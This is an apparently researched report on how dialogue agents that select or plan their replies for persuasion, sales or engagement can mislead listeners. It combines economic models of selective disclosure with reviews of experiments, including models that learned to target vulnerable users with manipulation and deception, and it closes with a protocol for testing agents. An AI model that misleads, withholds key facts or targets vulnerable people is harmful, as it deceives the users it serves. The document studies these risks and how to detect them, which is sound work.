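| 20 | 64% | 75% | 40% | −0.15 |
| 50 | 92% | 95% | 32% | −0.35 |

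Every row uses the same language model. The rate of misleading replies passes 3/7 at 11 drafts, and with that many or more, customers would do better to ignore the agent. They cannot notice this, because each reply looks like one the model might have written on its first attempt.

The calculation assumes that drafts are independent, that the scoring model always picks a misleading draft when one is available, and that a misleading reply always produces a sale. But misleading drafts may be concentrated in certain conversations. If they made up 10% of drafts in half of the unsuitable cases and never occurred in the other half, the rate would be 36% at 12 drafts and 44% at 20, and it could never exceed 50%. If the scoring model picked an available misleading draft only half the time, the rate at 12 drafts would fall from 46% to 23%. If its scores did not depend on whether a draft was misleading,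 the rate would stay at 5% however many drafts the agent wrote.

The 5% could also be too low, because the models Abdulhai and colleagues tested deceived far more often. A planner that prompts its model for particular tactics, as GDP-ZERO does, may raise the share further.

### Misleading with true facts

Suppose the headphones are comfortable for 60% of customers and, independently, quiet enough for 50%, and a customer needs both. The product again suits 30%. The agent knows whether each customer would find the headphones comfortable and quiet enough, and it can prove either fact. Customers believe what the agent tells them and don't consider why it chose to mention it.

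| What the agent reports before the customer decides | Sales | Customer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 30% | 0.3 |
| Only whether they are quiet enough | 50% | 0.1 |
| Only whether they are comfortable | 60% | 0 |
| Whichever fact is favourable | 80% | −0.2 |

Reporting only on comfort has the same results as the 3-in-7 rule. A customer who learns that the headphones are comfortable puts the chance that they suit her at 50% and buys. The last row is worse for her because the agent picks the fact to fit the customer. It says the headphones are comfortable if they are, but mentions only the quiet if they are quiet and uncomfortable. A customer who knew this would infer from "they're quiet" alone that the headphones were uncomfortable.

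A second speaker with the opposite interest can correct the false impression created by one speaker's choice of evidence. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a model in which a jury treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, although the litigants chose it. When both litigants produce evidence, the jury reaches the decision it would have made with full information. A customer talking to a shop's dialogue agent normally lacks this correction because they hear only the shop's side.

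The order of the facts matters for the same reason. A customer who hears both facts before deciding, and updates correctly, ends up with the same belief in either order. But if she buys as soon as she is convinced, the agent sells to 60% of customers when it mentions comfort first and 50% when it mentions noise first. Scoring single messages may not reveal this difference. An agent that looks ahead can find it by using simulations to predict when the customer will stop asking.

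An agent that wants to keep someone in a relationship can also benefit from choosing when to reveal information. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) describes a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely in which a situation may change permanently at some unknown moment, and the listener acts once she thinks it probably has. The sender's best policy is to say nothing until she is about to act, then release the news at random, so that hearing nothing reassures her. A subscription service could use this policy to delay cancellations. Cheng and You also trained a small Llama model to persuade another language model by choosing what to reveal, and it performed comparably to much larger models.

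### What the agent gains by asking

Questions let the agent adapt its advice to each customer. Suppose half the customers are easy-going and buy if the product has at least a 30% chance of suiting them, the other half are cautious and need 70%, and all of them know the agent's rule. An agent that can't tell them apart does best by selling to every easy-going customer and no cautious ones, so 50% of customers buy. If it first asks how picky they are, it can still sell to every easy-going customer, and it can recommend the product to cautious customers just often enough that 70% of those recommendations are suitable, which sells to 43% of them. Total sales rise to 71%, and customers' average payoff is still 0.

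An easy-going customer who foresaw this would claim to be cautious, because she would then get the more accurate advice and average about 0.24. An easy-going customer who answers honestly gets less accurate advice and a lower average without knowing it.

Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, examine the same problem from the perspective of the person who decides how much to tell an AI system whose goals are uncertain. In their medical example, the system sees some of a patient's attributes and predicts whether the patient needs treatment. More information increases both the benefit from an aligned system and the harm from a misaligned one. The best policy in their model is to reveal attributes that identify rare groups with a high need for treatment, and nothing that distinguishes the other patients from one another. When a search agent asks its own questions, the designer no longer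 decides what information it seeks, unless the designer limits what it may ask.

### When suspicion ruins a good offer

The agent can also lose from having more to choose from, if listeners know that it is choosing. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, study a proposer who privately sees *K* options and puts one forward. Each option is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the listener, where *x* is random with an average of 1. A randomly chosen option is therefore good for both on average. A proposer facing a listener who can't evaluate the offer picks the highest *x*, which averages

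1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*

With three options, this comes to 1.83, so the listener still expects to gain 0.17 and accepts. With four, it comes to 2.08, so she expects to lose 0.08 and refuses.

The proposer may not know whether the listener can evaluate an offer. With eight options and a one-in-four chance that she can, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time. A listener who can't evaluate the offer accepts only about 17% of the time, because if she accepted more often, the proposer would do better by cherry-picking. Across both kinds of listener, only 34% of offers are accepted. The proposer's average payoff is 0.58 and the listener's is 0.10. Both would do better with an option drawn at random, which would give the proposer an average of 0.90 and the listener 1.03.

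This applies most directly to an agent that chooses which of several products to recommend. It also requires the listener to know roughly how many options there were and to think about how the agent chose. Most chatbot users probably do neither, so the immediate risk is that they trust it too much. If stories of bad recommendations spread, customers could also ignore an agent that gives good advice.

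### When selection is harmless or helpful

Search improves the advice when the objective is the customer's own result. In the drafts example, if the scoring model reliably scored honest replies higher, the agent would send a misleading reply only when every draft was misleading. The chance of that falls from 5% with one draft to 0.25% with two and 0.0125% with three. Under cheap talk, common interests also make full honesty possible, since the agent gains nothing by misreporting. The effect of moderately closer interests is less certain, as Kamenica and Gentzkow find that with a committed sender, making the two sides' preferences more alike can reduce what the sender reveals.

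Even an agent that only wants a sale can be useful to a buyer when it has several things to sell. Wolitzky presents an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two products and doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The values to the buyer of each product and of buying nothing are all spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the seller truthfully says which product is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and the buyer is better off. But even a slightly higher commission on one product gives the seller a reason to name that one, whether or not it is better.

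Longer conversations can also help listeners. Wolitzky covers a result by Krishna and Morgan for a biased adviser like the one in the spending example. Both parties can do better than with a single message if they talk, let chance decide whether the adviser may say more, and then talk again.

It makes a large difference whether the customer can check the agent's claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two extremes, and says that a speaker in a verifiable-disclosure model can withhold information but can't lie. If the agent in the product example can prove that the product suits a customer whenever it does, it will do so, because proof wins the sale. A customer who gets no proof can then conclude that the product doesn't suit her. The result is the honest outcome, with sales of 30% and an average of 0.3 for the customer. In the version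 with two facts, she would have to insist on proof of both comfort and quiet.

What the listener should conclude depends on what she knows about the results the agent could have shown her. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender runs one public test and can then run private ones, whose results it may hide. If the receiver knows how many private tests the sender can run, the sender can prove it has hidden nothing by showing that many results. If she is sufficiently unsure of the number, her suspicion can leave the sender with a lower payoff than it would get if it could commit.

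Whether suspicion hurts the sender depends on what the sender could still gain. In their example, the receiver takes a middling action when the chance of a good state is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one that is better for the sender when the chance is above 2/3. In the shop, a customer who is 50% sure buys the basic model, and one who is more than two-thirds sure buys the premium one. At 50%, the agent has a reason to check further and report only good news, so a customer who hears nothing more becomes suspicious. This problem doesn't arise with a single product, because the customer who is 50% sure already buys it. An agent that tries to upsell therefore has more reason to hide results than one with a single product to sell.

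Informed listeners can protect themselves but don't always protect others. In Ali and colleagues' model, the chance of meeting someone who can judge the offer gives the proposer a reason to choose an option that is good for both. In the one-product example, the agent has nothing else to offer. It loses no sale by recommending an unsuitable product to an expert, because she wouldn't have bought it if the agent had been honest either. The presence of experts therefore doesn't restrain the agent unless being caught harms it in some other way, such as through a bad review.

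### How much a listener can gain from a misaligned agent

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a limit on this gain. Their agent sees *n* yes-or-no facts, and the listener guesses each one, scoring a point for every correct guess. The agent scores a point for every "yes" guess, whether or not it is correct. The listener knows how likely each combination of facts is, and she knows the agent's rule. Let *R*₀ be her expected score without the agent, and *R* the highest she can expect under any rule that is optimal for the agent. Then

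*R* ≤ (*n* + *R*₀) / 2

By guessing the more likely answer to each question, she gets at least half right on average, so *R*₀ is at least *n*/2. Therefore, *R* is at most 1.5 times *R*₀.

The proof first caps the combined expected score of the listener and the agent. They can't both score on a fact whose true answer is "no", so their combined points are at most 1 on a "no" fact and at most 2 on a "yes" fact. Yachbes and Tardos then describe a strategy that guarantees the agent a certain share. The agent draws a second set of facts from the same distribution as the real one and shows the listener both sets without saying which is real. Each set is equally likely to be the real one, so she may as well guess "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". An optimal rule earns the agent at least as much as this strategy, so the listener can get at most what remains under the cap.

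When the facts are independent of one another, the listener gains nothing. In the product example, the simplest case, there is only one fact. Without the agent, the customer is right 70% of the time by assuming that the product doesn't suit her, and the 3-in-7 rule leaves that figure unchanged. The listener can gain only when the facts are linked, so that the agent can't push one answer towards "yes" without revealing something about another. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six linked facts in which the listener's score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31 or about 1.26. The highest possible ratio therefore lies between 1.26 and 1.5.

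This is the maximum benefit. A listener who knows the rule also never has to score below *R*₀, because she can ignore the agent and score *R*₀. If the rule is hidden, she may score lower. For example, a customer who trusts an agent that always tells her to buy is right only 30% of the time, compared with 70% on her own.

### Listeners who don't update by Bayes' rule

The calculations for customers who know the rule assume that they work out the probabilities correctly. Cheng and colleagues, whose simulated listeners follow equations for belief updating, include one known as Grether's model. For the product example, it says

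odds that the product suits = (3/7)^*α* × (1/*q*)^*β*

Here 3/7 is the odds that the product is suitable before any advice (30% to 70%), and *q* is again the share of unsuitable cases in which the agent recommends the product. Bayes' rule has *α* = *β* = 1. A lower *α* means the listener neglects how rarely the product suits anyone, and a lower *β* means she reacts too weakly to the recommendation. She buys if the odds after the recommendation are at least 1. The table gives the agent's best rule for three listeners.

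| Listener | *α* | *β* | Unsuitable cases in which the agent recommends | Sales | Customer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 43% | 60% | 0 |
| Neglects the 30% figure | 0.5 | 1 | 65% | 76% | −0.16 |
| Reacts weakly to advice | 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 43% | 0.17 |

The second customer loses even though she knows the agent's rule exactly, so disclosing the rule wouldn't be enough to protect her. The third does better than a perfectly rational customer, because the agent has to give more accurate advice to persuade her.

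Reacting weakly to evidence can also hurt the listener. In the stubbornness formula from the previous section, a customer who gives 80% of the weight to her old belief is only 44% confident that the product suits her, even after conclusive proof that it does. She never buys, and misses the 0.3 she could have gained from an honest agent. Cheng and colleagues cite a result by de Clippel and Zhang that covers a broad class of systematic updating errors. No two different updating rules in that class have a fixed ranking across all persuasion problems, so a habit that protects a listener from one agent may hurt her with another.

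## What happened in experiments that selected replies for persuasion

The calculations in the previous section assume that a scoring model can recognise which replies will persuade a listener. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this on people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Their three experiments used 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults.

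Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the policy again. The model had instructions to argue for a set position without revealing that it was trying to persuade. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or office work. The effect of a persuasive conversation is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

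### Predicting the end of the conversation

In the second experiment, some participants talked to a model that wrote 12 drafts of every message. In the third, it wrote 20. A reward model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring draft.

During a live conversation, this reward model used the messages so far and one draft reply to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be, without simulating the remaining turns. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn, so a seven-turn conversation became seven partial ones, and trained the model to predict the whole conversation's persuasiveness from each part. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and later ratings of the chat.

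Like the trained scorers described earlier, the reward model avoids the computation that rollouts require. But none of the models in the first experiment selected its replies, so the reward model learned only how conversations end when an ordinary model continues them. It can give credit to a question that usually helps later, but it can't work out a sequence of moves that ordinary models rarely make. Plain rollouts have the same weakness if an ordinary model writes the continuations.

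Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a reward model that scored only the immediate appeal of each message, so their results show what selection added, but not how much of that came from looking ahead.

### How much selection added

The clearest results come from two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Without selection, their conversations moved opinions by 7.3 points on average. Selection added 2.32 points, an increase of about a third. With selection, the smaller model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger system.

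Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and was much less effective than choosing among drafts of each message.

Participants were randomly assigned to a version with selection or one without it, and both versions used the same models and the same mix of prompts. The 2.32 points are therefore good evidence about the effect of search itself, at least in its simplest form.

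Selection made little difference for the frontier models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3). It had no measurable effect in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on top of an average effect of 9.8 points without selection.

The third experiment used more drafts, but this probably explains little of the difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 drafts averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 averages 1.87. How much the drafts differ matters more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also note that all the drafts for a message came from the same prompt. An agent that drafted one reply as a story, another as a list of facts and a third as a question would produce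 more variety, so they regard their figures as a lower bound.

Among participants who talked to frontier models in the second experiment, 4.1% of those who received selected replies dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2.8% of the others. This slightly resembles the case of the bargaining program whose human partners walked away, but the reason may have been the wait for 12 drafts. The gap was smaller in the third experiment. The main results held up when Hackenburg and colleagues counted the people who left as unpersuaded.

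### More claims, and more false ones

With selection, the Llama models also made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and the share of claims rated accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The number of false claims rises by more than the 2.22-point fall in accuracy suggests, because the listener also hears more claims. Suppose a model without selection makes five claims per conversation and 30% are inaccurate (both figures are invented), which gives 1.5 false claims. With selection it would make 6.15 claims, of which 32.2% are inaccurate, or about 2.0 false claims. Most of the increase comes from the larger number of claims.

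Other ways of changing a model affected accuracy too, and some had a much larger effect than selection.

| Change | Opinion change | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: send the best of 12 drafts | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama: imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Llama 405B: use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version in place of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

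OpenAI had trained the two GPT-4o versions differently after the initial training, and neither searched over its replies in this comparison. A simple instruction had a similar effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version to persuade with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. So the loss of accuracy mostly comes from making models more persuasive by any means, including search, which was a fairly mild method in this study.

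The model with the facts-and-evidence instruction was also the most persuasive. Across all the models, this instruction produced an average effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In these political conversations, an instruction to draw out the listener's views before arguing did worse on average than the bare one, although asking about the journey helped the assistant in the headphones example.

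### Did the falsehoods do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were more likely a by-product than the cause of persuasion. If they were the cause, a search for persuasive replies would favor falsehoods. The researchers suggest instead that people respond to the quantity of information, and that a model gets more facts wrong when it has to produce many of them quickly. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

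Two results suggest that making more false claims did not make the models more persuasive. When Llama 405B was told to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate, but it persuaded people no better than it did with the ordinary instruction to use facts and evidence. Across all the experimental conditions, those with more false claims were not more persuasive for a given total number of claims.

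The fabrication test is weaker than it looks, because the model hardly followed the instruction. Accuracy fell by 2.51 points, which is about half an additional false claim in a conversation with 20 claims. Even if false claims persuaded people as well as other claims, this would move opinions by only about 0.15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −1.74 to 0.28, so the test could not have detected a change that small.

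In part of the first experiment, conditions with more false claims were clearly less persuasive. This comparison across conditions is hard to interpret because that part included some very small models, which were probably bad at both facts and persuasion.

The evidence still favors the by-product account. The imitation-trained Llama models became more accurate without becoming less persuasive, which would be odd if false claims had been what made them persuasive. The distinction matters little to listeners, who can end up with false beliefs in either case.

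Counting false claims also misses some kinds of manipulation. The fact-checking model rated each claim separately, so a conversation made up of true but one-sided facts would get a perfect score. For example, an agent that mentions only that the headphones are comfortable would pass.

To estimate how persuasive these methods could be in combination, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, given the language model, the instruction, the training and the use of personal data. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% (nearly seven) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate, in an average conversation.

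### Personal data made little difference

Hackenburg and colleagues tested, in three ways, the common worry that an agent will be much more persuasive if it knows who it is talking to. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, and gave the reward model those details when it chose between drafts. The details included age, education, political party and trust in AI.

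Personal data added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of using it added more than one point in any of the experiments. This fits the finding that most of the persuasive effect came from information, since a good fact may be about equally persuasive to everyone.

In the previous section's example, the agent sold much more after asking customers how picky they were. The two results are compatible because the example depends on customers who differ sharply in how much convincing they need, and on an agent that can give each type different advice. In the political experiments, everyone on the same side of an issue heard broadly the same case, and the personal data supplemented a conversation in which people were already explaining what they thought.

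### Opinions and actions

A shop cares more about what customers buy than about their opinions, and changing one may not change the other. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

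A persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second, which used different instructions. The experiments varied the models and their instructions, so they measured how persuasive current models are but not how much selecting replies would add.

The experiments bear on what a reward model should predict. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition was unrelated to the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). Across the eight strategies in the second, the correlation was 0.18, also not significant. Of those eight, the facts-and-evidence instruction changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model mix all the strategies increased signing by 23.7 points.

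If the same were true of individual replies, selecting for one outcome would barely improve the other. If choosing the highest-scoring of 12 drafts on one measure gains an agent 1.63 standard deviations on that measure, it would gain 0.05 × 1.63, or about 0.08, on a second measure that has a correlation of 0.05 with the first.

But neither 15 conditions nor eight strategies are enough to rule out a link. With only eight, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal for the facts-and-evidence instruction is more informative because it comes from a direct comparison of large groups of people.

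The by-product account therefore may not apply to selling, where a reward model trained on sales could end up selecting replies that pressure people. The account is based on changes in opinion, which increased with the amount of information. In these petition campaigns, information had no such advantage, and the strategies that did better included asking people to plan when they would act and getting them to agree to small commitments first.

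### One adviser who has read the story

In the political conversations, the model had no private information about the issue. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) centers on such information. An expert model could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. A judge, either a person or another model, had to answer a question about the story without reading it, choosing between the correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

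In consultancy, the judge gets help from one expert, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge knows the answer can be wrong and may ask questions over three rounds. In debate, two experts argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims.

The experts used best-of-N selection. For each argument, an expert wrote up to 32 drafts (16 in the main tests), and a scoring model without access to the story picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This was immediate selection because it did not look ahead beyond the current argument.

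| What the judge had | People's accuracy | GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 60% | 48% |
| One expert, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing experts | 88% | 76% |

A single expert helped people on average, even though it was wrong half the time and chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. People did well when the expert was right but much worse when it was wrong.

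Khan and colleagues then varied the number of drafts, with models as judges. As the number rose, a single expert became more convincing when it was wrong, by more than when it was right, and accuracy fell. If the judge accepts the expert's answer with probability *c* when it is correct and *w* when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is

(*c* + 1 − *w*) / 2

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that more drafts raise *c* from 80% to 84% and *w* from 50% to 62%. The expert wins more often overall, but accuracy drops from 65% to 61%. Khan and colleagues suggest that *w* rises faster because developers have already trained these models to be helpful and honest. The models would therefore argue well for correct answers on the first attempt, so selection could improve their arguments for wrong answers more, including by finding deceptive approaches.

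This is the closest experimental match to the drafts table in the previous section, where more drafts turned a mostly honest adviser into one that customers would be better off ignoring. One difference is that these experts had explicit instructions to defend the wrong answer. They would have done so without the search, but the search made them better at it.

The trend with more drafts comes only from model judges, though the accuracy figures in the table don't depend on them. The main test with people used 16 drafts throughout. Earlier practice rounds with people used fewer drafts, but they also used different questions and prompts, so they can't show how the number of drafts affects human judges.

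As in the Reddit study discussed earlier, different things seemed to persuade models and people. Model judges rated GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 far apart as debaters, but people judging the debates were about equally accurate with either.

### Why people believed the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the wrong verdicts with a single expert, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an expert defending the wrong answer. The expert quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and left out the ones that refuted it. The judge often asked for contrary evidence and got none, but an honest expert would also have had none to offer, so the judge couldn't tell whether the expert was honest. Only 14% of these errors came from judges who believed an expert that had no plausible evidence.

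The quotations in these arguments were often genuine. The experts had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and the judges knew to trust only verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate with one expert and with two, because the experts could lie more easily. When they removed the arguments instead, accuracy was higher than with arguments and quotations together.

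Verified quotations thus prevented an expert from inventing the story, but they couldn't stop it from choosing what to show.

### Two experts who disagree

With two opposing experts, more persuasive arguments made the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues measured each expert's skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use, and gave every model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If the first is higher by *A* points, two copies of the same model should produce the correct verdict with probability

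1 / (1 + 10^(−*A*/400))

A 100-point advantage for the side with the truth gives a judge accuracy of 64%, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%, the accuracy GPT-4-Turbo reached as a judge. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more skilled debaters had larger advantages. Selecting replies for persuasion made both sides more persuasive, but it helped the side with the truth more.

The same selection method therefore had opposite effects depending on whether the expert faced an opponent. A judge who heard from only one expert had to think of any missing evidence themselves, whereas an opposing expert had read the same story and had a strong incentive to quote from it.

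Debate gives people little protection when the expert defending the truth argues poorly. In 67% of people's wrong verdicts, that expert had chosen poor quotations, such as repeating old ones when the story contained a decisive passage. Letting people ask the two experts questions didn't raise accuracy. Pooling several people's verdicts worked better for difficult questions, and with six votes it raised accuracy in debates to as much as 98%.

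This result may not apply to a shop or a political campaign. The two experts had equal skill and the same private information, and a story of 7,000 tokens is easy to quote from. Khan and colleagues doubt that the result would hold without verified evidence, because the dishonest side could invent a different story. They also used models trained to be honest, and don't know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

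### Selecting for longer chats

Operators might also select replies for objectives other than persuasion, such as keeping users talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example on a live service, the companion app Chai. The app used a reward model, trained on users' behaviour, to score draft replies by how likely they were to keep users talking, and rejected those that scored low. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this selection lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

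Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Even so, selecting among its drafts for a commercial objective increased conversation length and retention among real users. These measures can't distinguish a companion that people enjoy from one that makes it hard to leave. The results are evidence that selection can change how people behave, but they don't show whether it did so by manipulation.

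### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested directly for manipulation by using reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception to get it.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

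This result is about optimisation in general, since the models were optimised in training and didn't need to compare drafts to behave this way. The users were also simulated, and the 2% were those the researchers had designed to be vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how many real users would respond in the same way.

Even without such training, a search agent might target vulnerable people. If its simulation of the listener reflects signs of vulnerability in the conversation so far, manipulative drafts will score higher for vulnerable people than for others, and the agent will send them only to people they work on. This is an inference from how search operates, and Williams and Carroll didn't test it.

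Their finding also affects how to interpret the small benefit of personal data in the political experiments. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved slightly further, or that 2% of people moved about 20 points further and the rest no further. Hackenburg and colleagues think people differ little in how they respond to political messages, which favours the first interpretation, but the average alone isn't enough to confirm it.

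### Deep search, private facts and real people

None of the experiments in this section combined deep look-ahead, private information and real listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues used real listeners and a model trained to predict the outcome, but no rollouts and no hidden facts about the issue. Khan and colleagues used real judges and hidden facts, but scored only the next argument. Chai's experiment used real users, but its agent didn't simulate later turns and had no position to argue for. Williams and Carroll didn't use real users or search.

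The 2017 bargaining program had all three, but it was a small network with a narrow vocabulary, and Lewis and colleagues didn't count how often it feigned interest in worthless items. GDP-ZERO used a much better language model to plan ahead and talked to real people, but the only evidence on whether it manipulated them is their own ratings.

The size of the effect in the political experiments is a poor guide to what a deeper search would do in a sale. In those experiments, frontier models gained only 0.63 points from choosing among similar drafts, on topics where the listener could look up the facts. A sales agent that chooses among varied drafts, plans several turns ahead and uses records the customer can't see could gain more from searching, but it would also have more chances to be wrong about the customer.

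## Testing a search-based agent for manipulation

A team can test whether its agent manipulates listeners with a small five-step experiment. The experiment needs an agent that searches for its responses, real listeners, and a fact the listeners don't know.

1. Fix the base model, its instructions and its sampling settings. Vary only the number of drafts (*N*), the look-ahead depth and the objective. An agent with one draft has nothing to choose from, so a single group with *N* = 1 can serve as the comparison for every depth and objective.
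2. Give the agent a fact that matters to the decision and withhold it from the listener. For the shop, this is the returns record. Let chance decide whether the record is good or bad, because otherwise an agent that discouraged every purchase would pass.
3. Ask listeners what they believe before and after the conversation, and record what they choose.
4. Show another group of people everything the agent knows, without a conversation, and ask them the same questions. Their answers show what a fully informed listener would believe and choose.
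5. Repeat the conversations with new listeners who also know the fact.

The base model has to stay fixed when the number of drafts changes, or a team couldn't tell which change had affected the results. Models differ a great deal even without search. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models persuade a buyer to view a house, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.20 and the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.67 on their 0-to-1 measure of how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the truth.

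Suppose the returns record is bad, and these shares of customers buy the headphones (the numbers are invented).

| Agent | Customer doesn't know the record | Customer knows the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sends its only draft | 30% | 14% |
| Sends the best of 12 drafts | 48% | 18% |

Selection adds 18 points when the customer doesn't know about the rumble and 4 points when she does. The 14-point difference is the part of the effect that depends on unequal information. The other 4 points could come from better arguments or from pressure, and the transcripts may show which. If 12% of the fully informed group buy without talking to any agent, even the single-draft agent sells to many people who wouldn't want the headphones if they knew the facts.

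In the last step, the agent's simulated listener needs to be given the fact too. Otherwise the agent plans for a customer who doesn't know it, and some of the drop in sales may be due to bad predictions.

One of the objectives tested should be how well the customer's decision turns out for them. If the agent misleads people when it selects responses to increase sales, but not when it selects them to help customers decide well, the team should change the objective before abandoning search.

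A tester can also reveal the agent's aims and tactics to users, though the result is harder to interpret. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw its tactics and hidden incentives named on screen during the chat shifted 78% less towards that objective. Some of the reduction may be general distrust, since calling an adviser manipulative can also discredit its true statements. Revealing a plain fact, such as the returns record, avoids this problem.

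### Measuring false beliefs

Abdulhai and colleagues call their measure belief misalignment. It compares the listener's errors at the end of the conversation with those at the start:

(1/*n*) × (Σ |*φ*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ,end| − Σ |*φ*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ,start|)

Here *φ*ᵢ is 1 if fact *i* is true and 0 if it is false, *b*ᵢ is how strongly the listener believes it, and *n* is the number of messages the agent sent. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deception. Their ratings correlated with this measure at 0.788, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements.

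The formula needs some changes before a tester uses it on a search agent. Suppose the headphones are comfortable but not quiet, and the customer's belief in each claim starts at 0.5. After three messages, she is at 0.9 on comfort and 0.7 on quiet. Her total error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8, so she scores as better informed, although she is now more wrong about quietness, which is what she asked about. Reporting the error for each fact separately fixes this. Dividing by *n* also gives better scores to agents that take longer, because the same false belief counts half as much after ten messages as after five.

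Comparing a customer's beliefs only with what she believed at the start misses omissions. If the assistant changes the subject and her probability for "quiet" stays at 0.5, her error hasn't grown. The fully informed group's probability would be close to 0, so comparing hers with theirs shows what she didn't learn.

Abdulhai and colleagues used a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs, but a tester with real participants can ask them what they believe. Asking about train noise before the chat may prompt participants to raise it with the agent, so the tester should include that question among several others about the product.

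### Choosing the comparison

As an invented example, suppose 40% of customers buy unsuitable headphones with no advice, 30% after an agent's unselected replies, 38% after its selected replies and 45% after talking to a human salesperson. A critic could correctly say that selection raises bad purchases by eight percentage points, and the shop could correctly say that fewer customers buy unsuitable headphones with its agent than with its staff or no advice. The comparison with unselected replies measures the effect of search, while the other two help in deciding whether to use the agent.

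Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* uses research on loneliness to show that a chatbot's apparent benefit depends on what it is compared with. People who talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, while people who watched YouTube or sat with their thoughts did not. But talking to an anonymous stranger online helped about as much as the chatbot. The choice of comparison could also matter in court. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin finds no explanation in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to.

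Salvi and colleagues had one group talk to a chatbot that was not instructed to persuade. It listed the sponsored books first and described them neutrally. In this group, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book, which was close to the share on the search page and less than half the share with the persuasive chatbot. Without the neutral chatbot, a reader might have blamed the chat format for an effect that came almost entirely from the instruction.

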